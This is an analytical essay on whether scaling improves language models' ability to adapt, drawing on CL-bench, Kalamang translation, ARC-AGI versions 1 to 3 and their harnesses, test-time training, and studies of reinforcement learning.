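In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2023) attribute abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models to in-context learning combined with the models' memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, a jump in a reasoning score is poor evidence that scale has created a new ability to reason. But this doesn't support the strong claim that scale adds no ability to adapt, because in-context learning could itself be improving with scale.

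### Thousands of examples and a grammar book

GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens, which limited it to about 100 short examples. Newer models have much larger windows. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples have produced substantial gains on many tasks. But performance eventually levels off and can even decline. Extra examples help only if they are relevant, varied and well organised, and some researchers now try to select the most influential examples or give them more weight.

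These gains come from longer prompts and not from larger models, so on their own they are not evidence about scale.

Long prompts can also contain explanations. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave language models a linguist's description of Kalamang, the language that Patel raised with Chollet, along with a word list and translated sentences. There is almost no Kalamang online, so the models could not have learned much of it in pretraining. The models' translations were promising, but not as good as those of a person who had learned from the same material.

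*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) separated the book's example sentences from its explanations and found that the examples accounted for almost all of the benefit. The models generalised mostly from translated sentences and made little use of the stated grammar rules, although they had seemed to be applying them. They were still adapting, because they translated new sentences in a language they had barely encountered.

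Kalamang is therefore hard for either side to explain. A retrieved template, Chollet's explanation, doesn't supply the language's vocabulary or word order. But someone who understood the grammar should have learned more from several hundred pages explaining it.

### Rules that exist only in the prompt

For *CL-bench*, experts wrote 500 contexts full of unfamiliar information and 1,899 tasks based on them, spending about 20 hours on each context. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks, so it could not have relied mainly on stored knowledge for the tasks it solved with the context.

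With the context, ten leading models of the time solved an average of 17.2 percent. The table gives results for four of them.

| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
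| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

These scores probably understate how well the models learned. An answer passes only if it meets all of a task's criteria, which average 16.6 per task and include some about formatting. A model that met each criterion 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 17 percent of tasks. At 95 percent, it would pass about 43 percent. This calculation is rough because real errors tend to occur together, but a model can get most of each answer right and still score low.

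Models did worst when they had to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment, and better when the context stated the rules. Every model solved more than 29 percent of the tasks on interpreting laws and regulations, while most solved fewer than 15 percent of those on invented mathematics. When they failed, stronger models ignored the context less often than weaker ones but misapplied it about as often. They seem to have improved more at finding the relevant rule than at applying it.

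Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort increased its score only modestly, from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, and more reasoning improved GPT-5.2's results little or not at all on several kinds of task. GPT-5.2 also scored lower than GPT-5.1, so a newer model is not always better at learning from its prompt.

*CL-bench* doesn't compare models by size, but Wizwand's *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench*, a leaderboard dated May 2026, lists two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 using the same method, ContextGuard. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.85 percent and the 9-billion-parameter model scored 15.8 percent. Both scored 13.57 percent on tasks involving data and simulations. Chance could explain much of the two-point overall gap. Without ContextGuard, the larger model scored only 10.43 percent, so the method made more difference than the increase in size. These figures are second-hand and cover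 only small models, so they are weak evidence about scale.

Other methods have helped less. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve and found limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt.

The ten models in the original test are about a year old, and there are signs of rapid progress since then. On Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which models replay an obscure board game and keep notes, practice brought no measurable benefit in July 2026. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more of the 21 objectives in one version of the test. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which measures improvement over a series of related tasks, ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly above Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about 60 percent more to run. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these models, so neither benchmark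 can show what scale contributed.

### Easy rules and hard rules

These results can be reconciled with those of Jin and colleagues if harder rules need larger models. Jin and colleagues found that pruned models and smaller ones kept most of their ability to learn simple rules from examples. Accuracy on a very hard rule stays near chance until a model is large enough to begin learning it, then rises with size and levels off once the model has mastered the rule.

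The GPT-3 results include tasks at each of these stages. The largest model had mastered two-digit addition, so a larger one could not have improved. Scores on the symbol task were rising steeply, while scores on judging whether one sentence implies another were barely better than guessing. A researcher could find that size makes no difference or an enormous difference, depending on which task they chose.

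Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern with meaningless labels. Even small models could learn to sort film reviews into "foo" and "bar". On one set of questions about whether one sentence implied another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored no better than chance, while the one with 540 billion did much better. Pan and colleagues also found that performance improved less with size on implication than on sentiment, which makes sense if most of their models were too small to have begun improving on the harder task.

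But judging implication is itself a skill, and the smaller models may have lacked it. They might have been able to learn what "foo" meant if they could have told the two kinds of sentence apart. Rules about numbers are better in this respect. Jin and colleagues used lists of four small whole numbers. Wei and colleagues used lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 1,000. They gave the models 32 examples and asked which side of a hidden threshold a new list fell on. OpenAI's strongest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, while the weaker ones never beat it by more than 9. This fits the idea that harder rules need larger models, but OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the Codex models either.

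The evidence that larger base models are better at learning arbitrary labels is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are better at discovering complicated rules. A better comparison would test whether base models can discover increasingly difficult rules, and whether they can apply each rule when a separate prompt states it. If small models could apply a rule but not discover it, and larger models could do both, the difference would be hard to attribute to stored knowledge.

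## What have the ARC-AGI tests of adaptation shown?

The hard part of the ARC-AGI tests is discovering a rule, and applying it takes little knowledge. That makes them the closest thing researchers have to a standard test of adaptation. Chollet published the first version in 2019, and his organisation, ARC Prize, released a second version with harder puzzles in March 2025 and a third made up of games in March 2026. For years, critics of scaling cited low scores on version 1 more than any other evidence for the strong claim. By November 2026, the best model scored above 95 percent on all three versions.

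### A grid puzzle

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format of versions 1 and 2 in *ARC Prize 2025*. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and the test-taker gets two attempts to work out the new output from the examples. Language models receive the colours as numbers. Here is an invented puzzle, easier than most of the real ones:

```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
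2 2 0 0     1 1 0 0    3 0 0 0     0 0 0 0    0 1 0 0
2 0 0 0  →  1 0 0 0    0 0 4 4  →  0 0 3 3    1 1 1 0  →  ?
0 0 0 1     0 0 0 0    0 0 4 4     0 0 3 3    0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0    0 0 0 2
```

A rule that fits both examples is that the larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, which then disappears. Deleting the 1 and turning the 2s into 1s would explain the first example but not the second, which contains no 1s or 2s. Giving the upper shape the colour of the lower one also fails on the second example, where the lower shape changes. Under the rule that fits both, the cross of 1s in the test grid should become a cross of 2s, and the single 2 should disappear.

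The puzzles rely on concepts that children typically acquire before they turn four. Each puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize bases its official scores on puzzles it has not published.

Two people who tried the hidden part of version 1 scored 97 and 98 percent, and each solved the puzzles the other had missed. For version 2, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisation's paper on the third version, reports an average solving time of about 30 seconds for a version 1 puzzle and 300 seconds for a version 2 puzzle.

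### A game without instructions

A grid puzzle supplies all the evidence about its rule. In version 3, players have to produce the evidence themselves by trying things out.

Each of the 135 games takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. The prompt contains an instruction to win, but no explanation of how the game works or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough for players to learn the basic controls, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs.

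ARC Prize has published some of the notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept while playing a game called s5i5. They show roughly how a player gets through a level:

1. The player clicks on a cell and compares the grid before and after.
2. Some cells turn out to be controls. Astra noted that the one at (59, 11) lengthened a mechanism in colour 14, the one at (39, 4) shortened a mechanism in colour 9, and the one at (49, 18) rotated part of the machinery.
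3. The player keeps track of the current state. Astra recorded the length of each mechanism and how far a central hub had turned.
4. The player works out a sequence of moves. One of Astra's plans was to extend mechanism 8 to a length of 3, retract mechanism 10 to 2, then shorten mechanism 8 to 1.
5. If the grid does not change as expected, the player has misunderstood a rule and has to revise it.

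Astra wrote that plan on the eighth and last level. Only four of the 11 people who tried the game completed it.

### Scoring the games

The score for a level depends on how many moves the player makes, including those spent finding out how the game works. Thinking between moves is free. If people typically complete a level in h moves and a model takes a moves, the model's score for that level is

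S = (h/a)², with a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the median among the people who completed the level. Each level's weight in the game's score is its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. Suppose a model plays a game with six levels as follows:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
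| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.06 and the weights to 21, so the model scores about 34 percent for the game, although it completed two-thirds of the levels. The overall score is the average across all games.

A model can therefore be quite competent and still score low on this scale. A model that completed every level but took twice as many moves as people would score 25 percent. One that matched people on the first level of every six-level game and then got stuck would score just under 5 percent. But a score below 1 percent means a model rarely completed even the first level, or needed far more moves than people.

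### What people score

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that humans score 100 percent. This means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person could complete them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

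The human baseline is stricter than an average person's performance, because the figure for a late level comes only from the players who reached it. It is looser in another way, because ARC Prize paid people $5 for each game they completed but nothing extra for using fewer moves, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. For people in a hurry, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it, so they might have needed considerably fewer moves if they had been trying to save them.

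ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median player in April 2026 because a lucky early choice could decide who came second. This change and a higher cap on level scores together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so the switch does not explain the large later gains.

### Scores before September 2026

In 2020, the winner of a public competition on version 1 solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the next four years, but those that answered without reasoning at length still scored close to zero. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* still described their results as poor. It calls them "base" models, a term it uses for any model without test-time adaptation, which can include models trained further after pretraining.

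This is evidence that scale alone did not make models good at unfamiliar puzzles, but it does not show that scale adds no ability to adapt. A model that found the right rule but coloured one cell wrongly would have failed the puzzle. The models also had to answer without working through the steps. As with the hardest tasks GPT-3 attempted, accuracy can stay near zero while the underlying abilities improve, because each task requires several of them at once.

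OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored above 80 percent on version 1 in December 2024. Version 2 came out three months later, with puzzles that required several steps, combined rules or used symbols whose meaning the test-taker had to infer. In June 2025, ARC Prize listed o3 at 6.5 percent and the leader, Claude Opus 4, at 8.6 percent. Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which did not reason at length, scored 0.0 percent. o3's success on version 1 therefore carried over only slightly to harder puzzles in the same format.

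Reasoning models then improved quickly on version 2 as well. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in December. GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 percent by July 2026, according to ARC Prize's running list of scores, *Results*.

Scores fell to almost zero on version 3. At its launch on 25 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 percent. Their successors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored no more than 1 percent. ARC Prize examined 160 of their games and found three systematic reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

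GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this still understated the model's ability. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of that record once it grew too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Also in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the hidden games.

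### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the results in September 2026. In the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table gives the scores and total costs for the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

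| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

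With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and effort set to "none" than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping track of what it had already worked out evidently helped Astra more than thinking longer before each move. More effort did make the adapter runs cheaper, perhaps because better planning wasted fewer moves.

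In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning set to "none" as with "low". This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness can carry forward. Even at "none", Astra still has whatever OpenAI taught it after pretraining, so it is not a base model.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as people do. Programs that search by brute force still need far more moves than people.

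The number of moves reflects planning as well as learning, because it includes moves made after the player has understood the rules. Astra may therefore have gained some of its advantage by planning better, not by learning from less experience. But a model that completes a level in half as many moves as a typical successful player must have worked out the rules within those moves, so the total still limits how much experience it can have had.

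Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Neither the version 3 score nor Chollet's 2019 formula counts computation, so Astra can beat people on both while being far more expensive.

### The results of December 2026

Other companies' models soon reached similar scores, which makes it less likely that Astra's result depended on something specific to OpenAI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the year's results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent with its provider's adapter, though it scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2 percent. ARC Prize also lists a score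 of 97.7 percent for Fable without naming the harness, which was presumably Anthropic's adapter.

Systems built for the ARC competitions have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, which runs offline on an open model. Because these systems were specially prepared for the test, their scores are weaker evidence of general adaptation than scores from models that nobody prepared for it.

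### Had the models practised on similar puzzles?

ARC Prize itself raised the most serious doubt about the scores on versions 1 and 2. Its hidden puzzles prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can prepare a model without seeing those puzzles. The developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these practice puzzles, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has already practised. The model's score would then reflect stored skill more than adaptation.

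There is some direct evidence that models had seen ARC material. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, the prompt represented colours only as numbers and did not mention ARC. The model still referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles.

This shows exposure, but not how much it helped. ARC Prize publishes hundreds of training puzzles for developers to use, and copies of the format are widespread online. ARC Prize wrote that it could not tell whether developers had deliberately overfitted their models to the tests, or how much the overfitting had raised the scores.

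Comparing versions 2 and 3 gives another reason for doubt. The table shows some of the scores on ARC Prize's list.

| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

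Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have almost the same scores on the grid puzzles, but on the games one scored 72 percent and the other less than 3. If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to adapt, models with such similar scores should not differ so much on the next test of it. Practice on grid puzzles would explain the gap, but so would the games' extra demands for exploration and a long memory. The list does not show which harness each model used, so different harnesses may also account for part of the gap.

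The designers of version 3 tried to make practice less useful. It has 110 hidden games and 25 public ones, whereas version 2 had about ten public puzzles for each hidden one. The hidden games are also harder, and most of what they require does not appear in the public ones. A developer could still have trained a model on many home-made games, and outsiders would have difficulty finding out. But even that model would have to discover a new game's rules by playing it, and Astra discovered them in few moves.

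Version 3 appears to provide much better evidence of adaptation than versions 1 and 2, but it does not show that the models would adapt as efficiently to tasks less like games.

### Is reasoning limited by knowledge?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that models could reason well only about subjects their training had covered. By then, reasoning models had done well in competition mathematics, programming and ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues concluded that such models could reliably automate a kind of task if the pretraining data contained enough knowledge of the subject and the answers could be checked. They wrote that human reasoning is not limited by knowledge in the same way. They thought that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations were still "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

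The contrast with people is overstated, because people also rely on prior knowledge. A good lawyer cannot reason well about particle physics without learning some first, and people solve ARC puzzles using concepts they have had since early childhood. It is more useful to compare how much new knowledge people and models need, and how quickly they can acquire it.

Version 3 tests adaptation directly, since no training document describes the hidden games. Its early results seemed to support Chollet and colleagues. In April, when the best models scored below 1 percent, *ARC-AGI-3* repeated that reasoning depended on knowledge of the subject and that the latest reasoning models had limited ability to handle new subjects. Five months later, ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models could do and accepted that it could work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games.

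These results contradict the January judgement if "knowledge coverage" means knowing the particular kind of task in advance. The judgement could still be right if the phrase also includes general experience of puzzles, mazes and video games, which any large training corpus contains. But a model that learns a new game using only that kind of background knowledge is doing much the same as a person. If every success counts as coverage after the fact, the claim no longer predicts anything. Chollet's earlier claim that models succeed by retrieving templates had the same weakness.

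### Which harness gives the right score?

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies. According to The Decoder, it answered OpenAI's complaint in July by saying that official scores use the same setup for everyone, with no provider-specific settings. It also thinks a truly general system should manage with only its own notes.

It had good reason to be wary of more elaborate harnesses. People can build their own understanding of a game into a harness, and the score then partly measures their intelligence instead of the model's. For example, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

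That objection doesn't apply to the adapter in the same way, because the adapter only preserves the model's own reasoning and adds no information about the games. People also remember what they were thinking one move ago, and they would probably play much worse if they forgot their reasons after every key press and had only brief notes. Testing with the adapter is therefore closer to how ARC Prize tested people, and the scores are better evidence of whether a complete system can adapt. The standard scores are better for comparing how well models perform without help, although they also depend on how well a model takes notes.

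On the standard harness, scores rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent to 62.7 percent in two months. Headlines in September often compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which came from a different harness. Better memory cannot explain the whole improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the public games with its reasoning preserved. Those games are easier than the hidden ones on which Astra scored 99.9 percent.

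### Small and predictable worlds

The games leave out much of what makes adaptation difficult elsewhere. They are deterministic, so pressing the same key in the same situation always has the same effect. One careful trial can show what a control does, whereas someone testing a medicine or a sales pitch needs many trials to separate its effect from chance. Nothing happens while the player thinks, there are few possible actions, and completing a level confirms that the player has found the goal.

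These features suit a model that forms a theory, tests it and then plans many moves ahead. In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could write and run code, and it built programs that did this. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for fighting and for predicting the guards' movements. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is impressive adaptation, but the method works so well partly because a short program can describe the whole game.

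The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in mid-2026 had more trouble in an open-ended setting, where they had to judge whether an experiment was worth running. But those agents used older models, so their results don't show how Astra would have done there.

The scores of Astra and its successors refute the claim that language models cannot adapt to unfamiliar tasks. But they do not test the strong claim about scale, because these are finished systems, not base models of different sizes.

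### Version 4

ARC Prize hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves.

Invention will be harder to score than the puzzles and games. A grid puzzle has a right answer and a game has a final level, but a new idea may be valuable in a way the test's designers did not foresee. The designers will also have to decide when a combination of old ideas counts as a new one, a question Patel and Chollet could not settle in 2024.

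## Did scale or something else produce the gains in adaptation?

Between 2023 and late 2026, when models mastered ARC Prize's games, developers improved pretraining, added far more reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer and built better harnesses. The final scores don't show how much each change contributed. But some experiments change only one of these factors, and others leave out pretraining altogether.

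### Learning puzzles without pretraining on text

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in October 2025, has 7 million parameters and has never seen ordinary text. It trains only on grid puzzles, including the worked examples that come with the puzzles it will be tested on. The network keeps track of the question x, its current answer y and a list of working numbers z. Chollet and colleagues describe how it improves an answer:

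1. The network updates z several times, each time using x, y and the current z.
2. It uses the new z to revise y.
3. It repeats both steps up to 16 times, starting each round from the revised answer.

TRM uses the same small network in every round, so it does a long calculation with few weights. It scored 45 percent on version 1 of ARC-AGI and 8 percent on version 2.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights on every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. The training aims for the shortest description of the grids provided. Writing out a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours cell by cell takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits, so three output grids take almost 1,000. A 200-bit rule that produces all three from their inputs saves nearly 800 bits, and the same rule will probably produce the missing grid too. CompressARC uses gradient descent to minimise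 the combined length of the network and whatever else is needed to reproduce the grids, rather than searching through rules one by one. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. CompressARC solved 20 percent of version 1 and 4 percent of version 2.

Others have had similar results. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, and it also scored 7 percent on version 2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules with the help of hand-written pattern detectors, and it solved 13 percent of version 2's public puzzles in about 30 seconds each on an ordinary processor. According to Faisal, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 36 percent on version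 2 by December 2026. The winning entry of 2025, which used a pretrained language model, scored 24 percent.

So a system can infer a new rule from a few examples without being trained on internet text. But these systems owe much of their initial advantage to their designers. For instance, Liao and Gu built CompressARC's network to treat rotated or recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, whereas a language model has to learn to do this. Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. In Chollet's 2019 formula, this help would count as priors or experience. None of these networks could follow a written instruction or learn an invented legal code.

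These results don't prove the strong claim either. They show that some adaptation doesn't require scale, but not whether scale helps. The best competition entry of 2026 scored 91 percent on version 2, far above any of these systems.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training starts with a pretrained model and updates its weights on each puzzle's own examples. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, first trained a language model on similar puzzles. Then, for each new puzzle, they did the following:

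1. They hid one worked example and asked the model to produce its output from the others. A puzzle with three examples gives three practice problems of this kind.
2. They rotated, reflected and recoloured each practice problem as a whole. The eight possible rotations and reflections alone turn three problems into 24.
3. They trained a small set of additional weights on these problems and left the original weights alone.
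4. They had the model answer several transformed versions of the real question, turned the answers back and took a vote.
5. They discarded the additional weights before the next puzzle.

Test-time training made the models up to six times as accurate as they were without it. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 53 percent on version 1's public puzzles, and 62 percent when combined with a system that wrote programs. The comparison isolates the effect of test-time training quite well, because the models were the same and the extra practice used only information already in the prompt. Evidently, the models had not learned all they could from the examples by reading them. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the tasks are more varied, the method raised the score only from 50.5 to 57.8 percent.

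The winning entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions both used test-time training. The 2025 winner, NVARC, used a model with only 4 billion parameters. Its team at NVIDIA explains that long reasoning wouldn't fit within the competition's time limit, so they moved the hard reasoning to the earlier step of preparing artificial practice puzzles.

More practice puzzles don't always help, though. Nguyen and Trinh (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026) continued training the NVARC model, which had already seen 3.26 million puzzle variants. With 1,920 real puzzles and better scheduling, its average score on version 2 rose from 29.0 to 33.1 percent. They also generated 95,993 new puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, but no version of the model trained on artificial puzzles beat the one trained only on real puzzles. This is some evidence against the idea that a developer can reach any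 score on version 2 with enough practice material, at least for a model this small.

By late 2026, models that kept their weights fixed during the test had overtaken the NVARC model. The system Frieder describes learns each ARC-AGI-3 game only through its prompt and its own files, where it records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. Updating the weights was important for adaptation in 2024 and 2025, but models can evidently adapt without it.

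### Thinking for longer

Many reasoning models have a setting for how long they think, which makes it easy to isolate the effect of test-time compute. ARC Prize tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on version 2 at several settings. According to Nguyen and Trinh, it scored 22.8 percent on "low" and 42.4 percent on the highest setting they mention. The weights and puzzles were the same, so thinking longer nearly doubled the score.

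Not all long reasoning is useful. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved a version 1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. They regard a chain of reasoning as a kind of program in ordinary language, which the model revises as it finds mistakes. A longer chain leaves more room for revision, but the model benefits only if it can detect its mistakes.

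The ability to adapt may come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal pretraining losses, so the gap in capability between them shows that something after pretraining mattered a great deal. But the gap can't show whether reinforcement learning taught o3 new ways to solve problems or made it use the ones it already had.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new solutions?

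Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 80 percent of the time and the second never:

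| Attempts | Base model, average of the two | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who asks once, but it has lost a solution that the base model could find.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. In contrast, a small model distilled from a stronger model's worked solutions did acquire new ways of solving problems.

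With hundreds of attempts, a model may also hit the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rare correct answers and found that it was often sound, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the result.

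*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, is the best-known reply. They suspected earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original already did well, the pattern that Yue and colleagues described reappeared.

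The two findings are compatible, since one concerns mostly short training on familiar subjects and the other long training on varied ones. The ProRL experiment also started with a model already trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek's much larger R1, rather than with a base model, so the model's later progress may have built on those solutions.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, that can matter a great deal. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. It would solve the problem once in ten billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the figure for each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem 35 percent of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it couldn't put together the complete solution. A base model gives some probability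 to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it could in principle produce almost any proof. Saying that it already had a solution therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts.

Some 2026 evidence fits the view that training mostly makes existing ability easier to use. Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, a simple relative of reinforcement learning. They also built a procedure that allocated the available time and checked answers by writing programs. Together these raised the model's score from 26.8 to 44.0 percent under the competition's time limit, with most of the gain coming from the procedure. The original model scored 42.4 percent without a time limit, so the training and the procedure mainly helped it do within the limit what it could already do with more time. But leading developers train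 on far more than a thousand examples, so this result is weak evidence about what their training adds.

These are also mostly tests of skill at mathematics and programming. For adaptation, it matters more whether reinforcement learning teaches habits such as forming a guess, testing it and dropping it when it fails, and whether those habits carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues found improvement on a type of puzzle they had left out of training, which suggests that some do.

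### The same weights in a better harness

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games depended remarkably on its harness:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old material | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

OpenAI got the first improvement with two settings that any developer could turn on. It trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning after each move puts them in a situation they were not trained for. With both settings on, the model spent less time on each move and wrote a sixth as many tokens in total. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were not developed for the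 test, were available to everyone, and were clearly reported along with the cost.

Schema does more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, designed it to make a model work like a physicist:

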